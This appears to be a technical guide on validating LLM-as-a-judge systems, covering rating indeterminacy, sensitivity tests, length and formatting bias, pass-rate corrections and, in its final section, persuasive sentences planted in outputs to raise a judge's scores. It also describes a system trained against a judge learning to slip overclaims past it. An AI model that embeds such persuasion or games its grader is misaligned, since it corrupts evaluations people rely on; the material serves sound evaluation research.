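In their account, people can rate the same output differently for three reasons: they interpret the task differently, they make careless mistakes, or they consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable and have to pick one. In the last case, people who hold the same view may give different ratings, and this can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge.

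Suppose a developer has 100 summaries and the criterion "The summary is plain". The answer is clear for 60 of them. The other 40 are borderline: the human raters consider both answers reasonable, but cautiously answer "no" when they have to choose. Judge A gets all 60 clear cases right and answers "yes" to the borderline ones, so it matches 60% of the human labels. Judge B gets 15 of the clear cases wrong but answers "no" to the borderline ones, so it matches 85%. The developer would choose judge B, although all of judge A's answers were reasonable.

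Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, judge A would then match an acceptable answer 100% of the time and judge B 85%. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option also works if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen in the usual way performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings. The loss should be small where nearly every output has a clear answer.

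The developer must still decide how to treat a disputed output. One option is to count a summary as overclaiming if at least a certain share of raters would say it does. Half is a common cut-off, but someone who publishes medical advice might choose a fifth. Guerdan and colleagues call the cut-off a policy decision. The best judge depends on the cut-off and on how the scores will be used. To filter summaries one by one, the developer needs a judge that makes the same decision as people on each summary. To report the share that overclaim, the developer can use a judge that gets individual summaries wrong, as long as its false positives and false negatives cancel out.

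Extra answer options don't repair a vague criterion, so the developer should settle what "plain" means before collecting any ratings.

### Invariance and sensitivity to meaning

Swapping the order of two outputs is an edit that should leave the verdict alone. Tests of judges have mostly used edits of this kind, such as changes of length, formatting or order. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge must also change its verdict when an edit changes the property in question. They measure two probabilities:

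S = the probability that the verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the judged property unchanged (invariance)

R = the probability that the verdict changes when an edit changes the judged property (sensitivity to meaning)

A judge that passes every summary has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither judge is useful, yet both average 0.5, the same as a judge with 0.5 on each. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of S and R is possible, because the two probabilities concern different sets of edits. Passing invariance tests, however many, therefore does not show whether a judge responds to meaning.

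They tested the judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some of their edits widened the claim's scope, the range of people or situations it covers. Others strengthened its commitment by removing a hedge or condition, or by adding a word such as "substantially". Control edits changed only the form. The table shows each type of edit applied to the sentence "In young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of dulaglutide lowered blood sugar more than a placebo over 26 weeks." The percentages come from the study's own sentences and are averages over its seven judges.

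| Edited sentence | Type of edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| In people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of dulaglutide lowered blood sugar more than a placebo over 26 weeks. | Wider scope: larger population | 29.9% |
| In young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of dulaglutide lowered blood sugar substantially more than a placebo over 26 weeks. | Stronger commitment: added intensifier | 23.5% |
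| In young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of dulaglutide lowered blood sugar more than a placebo. | Stronger commitment: removed condition | 37.9% |
| Over 26 weeks, a weekly dose of dulaglutide lowered blood sugar more than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Control: new word order | 8.4% |

A judge that accepts the original sentence should reject the first three versions and accept the last.

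One family of models wrote the edits, and a second checked that each edit changed only what it was supposed to. Three people then read all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and said which, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. An edit counted towards R only if at least two of them agreed that it had made the claim too broad or too strong. This left 116 scope edits, 130 strength edits and 96 control edits. The judge models came from different families from those that wrote and checked the edits.

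Human readers were essential. Chen and colleagues also asked the checking model whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original, and it answered yes for 24.1% of the scope edits and 8.8% of the strength edits. An earlier version of the process required this model's approval for an edit to enter the test. The model rejected all 12 strength edits it checked, each time identifying a change but labelling it unimportant. That process would have limited the test to edits that a language model could already detect.

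Judges also differ in how readily they change a verdict, so raw values of R are misleading. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a grade and converted the grades into verdicts, using a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher. At those cut-offs the seven judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, so they kept their verdicts after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with R = 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, with 0.093. Claude was also the least repeatable, so a developer who chose the most repeatable judge would have missed the most sensitive one. Even on the setting meant to minimise randomness, Claude gave the same sentence the same grade a second time in only 41% of cases.

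On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven changed their verdicts more often after scope edits, though for one the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues had predicted this direction and committed in advance to dropping the claim if the average gap was below 10 points. The gap was about 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 19.

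They had expected judges to overlook removed hedges and conditions because the edited sentence reads fluently and contains no trace of what is missing. The judges did detect removed hedges least often, at 21.0%. But they detected removed conditions more often than added intensifiers, and more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. The difference between scope and strength therefore holds on average but not for every kind of edit. A different grouping of the edits, made afterwards, fitted the results slightly better.

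The study tested a single property, in English. A judge that rarely detects a missing hedge may still be good at detecting a missing placebo or unwanted advice. Most of the seven judges were their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so stronger ones may do better. The invariance figure is probably too high because it excludes the two kinds of control edit that added length, and judges are known to be swayed by length. Those edits were dropped because the human readers could not agree on whether they changed the claim. The sensitivity figure may be too low if the readers misjudged some edits, or if a judge detected a change that its grades were too coarse to show.

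Two suggestions in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* remain untested. The first is that combining several judges, or several runs of the same judge, improves invariance but not sensitivity. The second is an explanation for Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking models for accuracy made overbroad conclusions more likely. The abstract attributes this to models narrowing the scope of their claims while expressing stronger commitment to them, but Chen and colleagues had not run the experiment.

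A developer can run a small version of the test on any criterion. For "The summary states how long the study lasted", the developer could take 30 summaries that state the duration, delete it from each, and count how many the judge now fails. To measure invariance, the developer could reword 30 summaries while keeping the duration and count how many the judge still passes.

### Labels that surface features can predict

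Judges agree with people more than we would expect, given how many changes of meaning they miss. Chen and colleagues suspected that the label sets were the reason, so they tested how well a program could match the labels without any understanding. They gave simple statistical models only the length of a response, counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, or short strings of characters. The models never saw the evidence for any claim.

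They examined five public datasets, four of which consist of pairs of responses with one marked as preferred. On those four, the best of the simple models picked the preferred response between 54.7% and 67.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses, which surface features predicted poorly. The highest figure was for the human votes from MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with those voters 85% of the time, on a somewhat different selection of pairs, and a model that uses only surface features can evidently achieve a good part of that agreement.

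RewardBench, a set for testing reward models, shows how hard the problem is to remove. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers tried to prevent length from giving away the answer by requiring preferred responses to be no longer than rejected ones. This reversed the bias. In the released data the preferred response is longer in 40.3% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did best, at 54.7%. Its designers wrote each response in three styles, so style varies among the correct responses as well as between correct and incorrect ones.

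A label can be correct even when a surface feature predicts it. A longer answer may be preferred because it is more complete, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the MT-Bench voters liked length itself or something that goes with it. But the result undermines the use of such sets as proof that a judge follows meaning. A developer who labels patient summaries can run the same check in an afternoon by measuring how well word count alone predicts the labels. If it predicts them well, the set needs more examples that break the pattern, such as good short summaries and bad long ones when longer summaries tend to be labeled good.

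### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 80% of a system's summaries on the criterion "The summary does not claim more than the study found." The actual share that meets the criterion may be higher or lower, depending on the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates. The true-positive rate is how often the judge passes a summary that meets the criterion, and the true-negative rate is how often it fails one that doesn't. The developer can estimate both by having people label a sample.

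The judge's passes come from good summaries it rightly passes and bad ones it wrongly passes:

observed rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − true-negative rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + true-negative rate − 1) ÷ (true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1)

With a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a true-negative rate of 0.70, the corrected figure is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 77%. The raw figure was only 3 points too high because the good summaries the judge rejected partly offset the bad ones it accepted.

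Suppose a developer trains the system against this judge, and the system learns to write overclaims that the judge doesn't catch. If the true-negative rate falls to 0.50, an observed rate of 80% means a true rate of 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or about 67%. The observed rate may even rise without any improvement in the summaries. If 77% of them still met the criterion, the judge would now pass about 85%, 5 points more than before. A developer who kept using the old true-negative rate would miss this, so the labels must come from the system's current outputs. They must also be separate from the labels used to tune the judge's prompt, since the prompt may work only on those examples.

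The correction is accurate only if its estimates are. If people found 40 failing summaries and the judge caught 28 of them, the estimated true-negative rate is 0.70, but with so few cases the real rate could plausibly be from about 0.56 to 0.84. The corrected pass rate then ranges from about 71% to 81%, even if the other two numbers are exact. More failing summaries would narrow this range, but a good system produces few of them. When the true-positive and true-negative rates add up to nearly 1, the judge is hardly better than chance, and the formula becomes useless because it divides by a number close to 0.

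A single pair of rates may also hide differences between kinds of output. A judge might catch overclaims in short summaries but miss them in long ones, so the overall rates would change if a system started writing longer summaries. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimate of a system's performance, and an extension lets the rates differ between groups of outputs.

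### How many human labels a judge can save

High agreement does not guarantee a small error in the pass rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a system's score by up to 15 percentage points in either direction if all its errors go the same way. Since the judge could overrate one system and underrate another, it is certain to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. The best models often differ by just a few points, so agreement alone would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right ranking. This is a worst case, because errors usually go both ways in practice.

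But rankings do go wrong even with fairly accurate judges. Dorner and colleagues graded the ten models that led on the multiple-choice exam MMLU in July 2024, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the exam's questions correctly, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one. A better model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, so the models that most surpass the judge lose the most points.

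Human labels can remove this bias. In one method, prediction-powered inference, the judge assesses a large number of outputs, people label a small random sample of them, and the developer adjusts the judge's overall average by the difference between the judge's and people's averages on the sample. If the judge passes 80% of 10,000 summaries, and in a sample of 500 it passes 81% while people pass 78%, the estimate is 80 − 3 = 77%. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. A better judge makes the estimate more precise, so fewer human labels are needed.

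Dorner and colleagues work out how many fewer. With an unlimited supply of judge verdicts and the best weighting of the two sources, each human label is worth

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

labels used alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. A correlation of 0.9 makes each label worth about 5.3, and one of 0.7 makes it worth about 2. The judge with rates of 0.95 and 0.70 has a correlation of about 0.68. A developer who would need 1,000 human labels without it still needs about 530 with it. After the true-negative rate has fallen to 0.50, the developer needs about 720.

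Their main result is that when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it assesses, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. This limit therefore affects developers of the newest models most, because they seldom have a stronger judge.

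The limit may not apply where checking is much easier than doing. A model that often omits a study's length from its own summaries may easily detect when another summary omits it, so the judge could be far more accurate than the system on that criterion. It is harder to judge whether a summary's claims are too strong for the evidence, and the results for the seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested give little reason to expect large savings there.

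## Testing and correcting for length and style

A judge's preference for long or tidy outputs is a bias only if it remains when the content is the same. A summary of the dulaglutide trial that mentions the placebo, the dose and the 26 weeks is longer than one that leaves them out, and a judge is right to prefer it. Layout can help too, since a patient may follow a few bullet points more easily than one dense paragraph.

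### The paired test

A developer makes a second version of an output that keeps the content but changes the length or presentation. They can pad the output by repeating or elaborating on what it already contains, turn prose into headings and bullet points, or change the tone or sentence structure. The judge then compares the two versions in both orders.

Suppose the developer pads 50 patient summaries to about twice their length. The judge prefers the padded version of 24 summaries and the original version of 8. The other 18 are ties, including those where its choice depended on the order. The difference between the two shares gives a score for the bias:

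bias = (24 − 8) ÷ 50 = 0.32

The score is 1 if the judge always chooses the padded version, 0 if it has no preference, and −1 if it always chooses the original. If the judge had no preference, a split as uneven as 24 to 8 among the 32 decided pairs would occur less than 1% of the time.

If the judge applies a pass-or-fail criterion instead, the developer counts changed verdicts. For example, the criterion "The summary states how long the study lasted" should get the same verdict for both versions of the summary. Since verdicts can vary between runs, the developer also needs to repeat a run on the same version to estimate how many changes to expect by chance.

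Someone also has to read the pairs, because an edit can change more than it should. For example, adding "Diabetes is a serious illness" as padding also adds a claim. Chen and colleagues dropped their lengthening edits because of doubts about such additions. Padding makes a summary less plain without changing its accuracy, so a judge should mark it down for plainness but not for accuracy.

A judge that calls every pair a tie would pass this test, just as a judge that never reacts would pass other tests of invariance. The developer therefore also needs pairs in which the judge should prefer the longer version because the shorter one omits something the reader needs, such as the comparison with a placebo.

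### From padded lists to length-controlled win rates

Zheng and colleagues ran an early paired test on 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals, so that a list of five became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in 2 (8.7%). The test was small, and a list that repeats every item has an easy fault to spot. GPT-4's successors could still respond to subtler differences in length.

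AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability the judge gives to the tested model's answer being better. The designers did not originally correct for length, because people showed a similar preference for longer answers in the data they analysed. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model, itself a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be as concise or as detailed as possible. Against the model's standard answers, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed answers 64.3%.

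This was not a paired test, since a request for detail can bring in useful content. Dubois and colleagues instead estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The model term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term multiplies a coefficient estimated for each model by a measure of how much longer its answer is than the baseline's. That measure levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one.

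The corrected win rate is the average of the win probabilities that the regression predicts for each instruction when the length term is set to zero. Suppose that for one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.46. With the length term, the regression predicts a win probability of logistic(0.06), or about 51%. Without it, the probability is logistic(−0.4), or about 40%.

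The baseline model's win rates ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Across the six models that Dubois and colleagues tested with the concise, standard and detailed prompts, the relative spread of the win rates fell from 25% to 10%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement was a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

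Correcting for length moved some models a long way in the ranking. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models trained on human preferences fell the most. Their developers may have been tuning them to the benchmark's bias toward long answers, although the change in ranking doesn't prove it.

The regression can only estimate the effect of length if a model's answers vary in length. When a model always writes more than the baseline, there is no data on how it would do at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this, so some corrected win rates may be wrong. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers to get the missing data.

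Chatbot Arena later applied the same logic to its human votes and called it style control. Its regression predicts each vote from the two models involved and from the differences between their answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The corrected ranking uses only the part of the prediction attributed to the models. But some voters may have wanted headings. Dubois and colleagues could check their correction against human rankings, while style control corrects the human rankings themselves and has no similar check. It therefore depends on a decision about what the votes should measure.

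### Formatting and padding in newer judges

Formatting now seems to sway many judges more than length does. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold text. Averaged over both orders of presentation, the bias towards markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the scale of the worked example.

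Judges might prefer markdown because it is easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers without knowing which position held the markdown. They preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. There were only two readers, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but it is hard to explain a gap this large by readability alone. The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics, where layout may help. For creative writing, Gemini's bias fell to 0.25 and Claude's to 0.

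To test for length bias, Soumik used 50 pairs in which a model had expanded a short answer, from 64 words to 178 on average, without adding facts. Among the judges, Llama 3.3 70B preferred the longer version, with a bias of 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one, with a bias of −0.12.

These results seem to conflict with a much larger audit. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured verbosity bias on MT-Bench as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, so the audit's correlations can stand beside his bias scores:

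| Judge | Audit: correlation of length with verdict | Paired test: bias towards the longer version | Paired test: bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The two columns on length can both be right because they measure different things. The answers in MT-Bench come from different models and differ in quality as well as length, so the audit did not hold content fixed. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, 40 have equally good answers, and the judge always picks the longer one. In the other 60, it picks the better answer, which is shorter in 50 pairs and longer in 10. The longer answer then wins half the time, so length appears to have no effect even though it decided the 40 pairs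 with equally good answers. The audit also did not measure formatting.

The audit still supports the conclusion that length did not drive the verdicts on those pairs with that prompt. Norman and colleagues limit the finding to a single pairwise rubric. The differences among the 21 judges' correlations are not meaningful, because with about 2,400 comparisons chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02. All 21 correlations were close to zero, which is a little surprising because surface features predict the human votes in MT-Bench fairly well, and these judges agreed with the voters 79% to 85% of the time when ties were left out. If length is one of those features, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate with it somewhat.

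Chen and colleagues compare the audit with a different set of labels, which a rule based on length alone matched better than a judge did. They attribute the length effect there to the labels rather than to the judge.

The audit's other results are also a reason not to trust a single summary figure. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts on every run, yet it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time.

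The newest judges now seem to penalize padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When they padded the better of two answers, all five models changed their verdicts clearly more often than they did on a repeat of the same prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead rewarded padding. An earlier benchmark padded only the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding keeps its correct verdict in that test and looks robust, so a developer should pad each answer in turn.

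It is debatable whether this dislike is a bias. The judges did not follow the prompt's instruction to ignore length. But the two answers in each pair were equally correct and complete. The better one was only clearer and more coherent, and padding may have removed that advantage.

Another way to isolate the effect is to count only verdicts that were correct before the edit. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges and reward models by adding a surface feature, such as length or attractive formatting, to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. Depending on the model, length overturned between 11.2% and 73.8% of the correct verdicts, and formatting between 12.2% and 61.9%. Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically for judging, had the highest figure for both. Accuracy on unedited answers was a poor guide to robustness. Two reward models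 were each right about 83% of the time, but across all the kinds of edit that applied to them, one lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other 23.3%.

The lower figures probably include a lot of noise, because Zhou and colleagues did not subtract the changes that a repeat run would produce. Across all 12 kinds of edit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times.

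### Attempts to reduce the bias

Soumik also compared a plain prompt with eight other ways of running a judge. For four of the eight, the table gives the range of changes from the plain prompt across judges, in percentage points. The comparison used 400 ordinary pairs of answers with human votes from MT-Bench, and 200 pairs from LLMBar in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

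| Strategy | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in both orders; call it a tie if the verdicts differ | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Score five aspects of quality alongside the verdict | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reason step by step before the verdict | +0.2 to +7.3 | 0 to +13.0 |
| Combine scoring and reasoning, in both orders | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

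The combined method did best on MT-Bench. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which cost about 15 times as much. Ties partly explain the pattern. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the judges did so only 3% or 4% of the time with a plain prompt. Showing the answers in both orders produces more ties, which brings those judges closer to people's ratings. On LLMBar, every pair has a winner, so each extra tie is a mistake.

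Greater agreement with people does not show that a judge has become less biased. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but its bias towards markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning step by step reduced that bias more reliably, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it also made GPT-4o, which had been nearly neutral on length (−0.04), prefer longer answers (0.26). No strategy reduced the preference for length in all the judges. Soumik ran these experiments between April and June 2025, so a developer with a newer judge would have to repeat them.

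He recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Using the same format is more reliable for markdown, since a judge can't reward headings it never receives. But it is unsuitable when layout is part of the task, and it doesn't change the wording.

Wording alone can raise a score considerably. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) searched for style changes that would raise a particular judge's scores while preserving the answer's meaning. The edited answers scored higher than the originals in more than 65% of cases, typically by 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. If a judge's scores vary between runs, some of the gain could come from selecting edits that scored high by chance, but probably not all of it.

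Standard style control did not stop these edits. Its regression adjusts only for the features someone has included, such as length and the number of headings, so it doesn't correct for a change of tone. The edits that worked also differed between judges and did not transfer easily from one to another. Passing the tests for padding and markdown therefore shows only that those two edits don't change a judge's scores.

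### Answers that need to be long

Correcting for length can lower a model's score for being thorough. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of which need detail. On those 50, it writes more than the baseline and wins 80% of the time because it includes what the baseline leaves out. On the other 50, its answers are as long as the baseline's and it wins 40% of the time, so its overall win rate is 60%. The judge's verdicts alone can't show whether the model did better on the first 50 because its answers were longer or because they were more complete. If the regression attributes the whole difference to length, the corrected win rate is 40%.

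The instruction term may absorb some of this if the baseline did badly against other models on the same questions. Dubois and colleagues also constrained the length coefficient slightly, so that the regression attributes results to the model's quality first. They wanted to block a trick that relies on the same confusion: a developer could shorten answers wherever the model does badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the corrected score.

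For everyday chat questions, the correction seems to remove more length bias than real differences in quality, since it brought the ranking closer to the one from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. This evidence is imperfect, because those voters may like length for its own sake. Asking for detail still helped after the correction. One version of GPT-4 won 33.8% of the time when asked for detail and 21.6% when asked to be concise, though some of that gap could be bias that the regression missed.

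A good average on everyday questions is weak evidence of performance on tasks where the right length varies. For example, a summary of a trial with four groups and serious side effects needs to be longer than a summary of a trial with one drug and one result. In one test, Soumik cut full answers of about 485 words to about 182, and the five judges preferred the full version 88% to 100% of the time. The extra length was clearly useful here, so a correction that cancelled this preference would have made the judges worse. RewardBench's limit on the length of good answers overcorrected in a similar way.

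For patient summaries, criteria about content are safer than a general penalty for length. The rubric can list what a summary has to include and add a criterion such as "Every sentence adds information that the others do not." The developer can check that padded summaries fail this criterion and that summaries with a necessary sentence removed fail the criterion for the missing content. If the summary has to fit on a one-page leaflet, a program can count the words so that the judge doesn't have to consider length.

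## Flattery, false authority and phrases that mislead the judge

Padding and formatting change how an output presents its content, but an output can also contain sentences about its own grading. For example, a patient summary could end with a statement that a diabetes specialist has checked it, or with praise for the grader's expertise. Neither sentence gives the patient any information about dulaglutide or corrects an overclaim earlier in the summary.

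Such sentences can raise a score because the criterion, the study and the summary all reach the judge as text in one prompt. Headings or markers usually show where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the summary only as material to assess. A sentence in the summary can therefore influence the verdict as if it were evidence about the summary's quality, or even an instruction from the developer. The judge often cannot check what the sentence claims, because it cannot consult the specialist and usually has no record of its verdicts from earlier calls. It can compare the summary with the study, and a verdict on overclaiming should depend only on that comparison.

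### Seven kinds of persuasion

Mathematics is a good subject for testing this because praise or pleading can't make a wrong solution right. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate mistakes in calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that the reasoning could be followed. Then 14 language-model judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added sentences of seven kinds.

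The table covers four of the judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. A case is one judge's average score on one benchmark, so there are 24 cases for each kind of persuasion. The last column averages the listed changes over all 24 cases, including those where the score fell.

| Appeal | What the added text does | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all cases |
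|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Says that the judge has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks the judge to reward the effort put into the solution | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Says that agreeing fits the judge's role or values | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Says that an expert has approved the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
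| Majority | Says that most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Flattery had a weak effect. It raised a typical score of 3.5 by 1.21%, or about 0.04 points, and most of that rise disappears when the average includes the cases in which flattery lowered the score. GPT-4o gave flattering solutions lower scores on five of the six benchmarks. It also gave lower scores on all six to solutions that included a claim that most people agreed with them. Appeals to consistency worked better, but they raised scores by an average of only 3.55%, or about 0.12 points. The largest single effect was on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the average score it gave on one benchmark rose by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19.

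These judges' high scores for wrong solutions were a bigger problem than their susceptibility to persuasion. Before anyone added a persuasive sentence, their average scores for wrong solutions ranged from 2.58 to 4.40 out of 5. A solution with a single error may deserve partial credit, but a judge that averages 4.40 is probably missing many of the errors. Even a small bonus from persuasion can still matter under GRPO when outputs would otherwise tie.

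Larger judges did not seem consistently harder or easier to persuade than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more cases than the 8B version did, and GPT-4o did so in more cases than GPT-4o mini. Hwang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may respond more to persuasive language because they understand it better. However, the smallest Llama model was among the easiest to sway.

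Asking the judge to compare two solutions did not remove the effect of these appeals either. On 100 questions, with each pair shown in both orders, Qwen 2.5 14B preferred solution A 36% of the time and solution B 41% of the time, and called the rest ties. With an appeal to consistency added to A, A won 42% of the time and B 40.5%. Nearly all of A's gain came from ties, which suggests that the appeal mostly changed the judge's verdict when the solutions were close. Six of the seven appeals raised A's win rate, and the appeal to pity lowered it slightly.

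Combining appeals to consistency and identity raised the same judge's scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% for consistency alone.

Hwang and colleagues also tried warning the judge to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution. The warning weakened some appeals, including consistency, but not identity or reciprocity. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to strengthen the appeals, because the judge repeated the persuasive language in its justification. Soumik found that asking for reasoning reduced judges' preference for markdown, so it helps with some biases but doesn't reduce every bias. The test of warnings used one judge and one benchmark, on which no single appeal had raised scores by more than 1.8%, so small differences between the prompts don't mean much.

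Persuasion could affect the judge's scores more for a patient summary than for mathematics, because a summary has no single right answer to check against. Hwang and colleagues did not test this.

### Majorities, citations and tone

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, a set of automated tests for 12 biases in judges. Each test changes one thing in a prompt and counts how often the verdict changes. The majority test follows two answers with a sentence saying that 60% to 90% of people prefer one of them. The authority test attaches an invented book, web address or quotation to an answer. According to Lukassen and colleagues, CALM's judges favoured answers with citations. *Justice or Prejudice?* concluded that judges can be reliable on specific tasks but need a lot of improvement for broader use.

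Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, and added a version that puts the invented citation on the better answer. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of verdicts that favored the better answer. The majority column gives the number of verdicts per 100 that changed when the prompt said most people preferred the worse answer, minus the number that changed when the same prompt was sent again.

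| Judge | Verdicts changed by a claimed majority | Accuracy with no citation | Accuracy with a citation on the worse answer | Accuracy with a citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 67% | 89% | 30% |
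| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 67% | 88% | 31% |

Claiming that a majority favors an answer now has little effect on these judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its original verdict 86% of the time when the claimed majority was 60%, and 75% of the time when it was 90%. The typical 2026 judge kept its verdict 93% and 89% of the time. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the claim in its explanation and dismisses it because popularity doesn't measure accuracy. Famous names have also lost most of their influence. When the worse answer carried the name of a strong current model and the better one the name of an old, weak model, the 2026 judges changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance.

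Citations still have a large effect, but it has reversed for six of the seven judges, which penalized an invented source while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. These six are more accurate when the source is attached to the worse answer, but only because they avoid the source. They also avoid the better answer when the source is attached to it, and the 2026 judges then pick that answer only 27% to 35% of the time. As with padding, a test that adds material only to the worse answer makes a biased judge look robust.

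The judges may not be wrong to mark answers down for citing these sources. The sources were fake and some were implausible, and a careful person might also distrust an answer that cites a nonexistent book. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat the test with real sources. Until then, a developer whose summaries name the study they describe should check whether the judge lowers their scores for naming it.

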